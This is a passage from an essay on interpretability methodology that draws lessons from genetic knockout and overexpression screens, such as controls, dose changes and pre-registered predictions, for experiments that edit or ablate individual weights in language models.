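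Even a successful rescue can support a wrong conclusion. Law and Sargent's earlier morpholino experiments suggested that the zebrafish gene PAK4 was necessary, and RNA rescue supported that result. When they inactivated the gene itself, in *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish* (2014), the fish developed normally and were fertile.

Niu and colleagues' screen shows why controls are useful. They measured 5,556 strains with an extra gene and 139 control cultures that carried the same ring of DNA without an added gene. Three of the control cultures passed the threshold for a delay in cell division. At that rate, about 120 of the 5,556 strains would pass by chance, and 198 did. Of those, 108 remained after each was measured twice more. The mutagenesis screen has no estimate of how many phenotypes to expect from edits that have nothing to do with a weight's function.

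Random edits used as controls have to match the original edit in the size of the change they cause, not just in the value written, because some columns have much larger inputs than others. Some controls should come from the same column. If saturating any other weight in that column has a similar effect, the phenotype is due to the column's input and can't be attributed to one weight. To support a claim about where a function is located, the original weight also has to differ from the controls when the researcher removes contributions instead of saturating weights.

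Testing many inputs is the check where language models have the greatest advantage over organisms. A researcher can run the same model on millions of texts, undo an edit exactly, or apply it at some tokens and not others. Hu and colleagues made a start by testing Zephyr's writer edits on 151 prompts. To support a claim about function, however, the tests should use removal and include texts that removal should not affect if the claim is right. Researchers also have to make the prediction before seeing the results, because with enough prompts someone can find a description that fits almost any set of altered outputs, as the many failed descriptions of weights in Pythia-70M show.

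A gene is still a much more natural unit than a weight. It usually makes a product that biologists can isolate and study outside the cell, and natural selection tends to preserve it only while it is useful. Training adjusts billions of weights together and can leave many of them useless. About 18% of yeast genes are essential, whereas Yu and colleagues found at most six weights per model whose removal ruined the model. Rotating the residual stream also roughly amounts to mixing a model's weights together without changing how the model works, and nobody can do that with a cell's genes. The checks may therefore work better on the directions and rank-one pieces that researchers extract from whole matrices. Like changing a gene's dose, multiplying such a piece by 2 or by 0 changes how much of it the model uses without changing its pattern.
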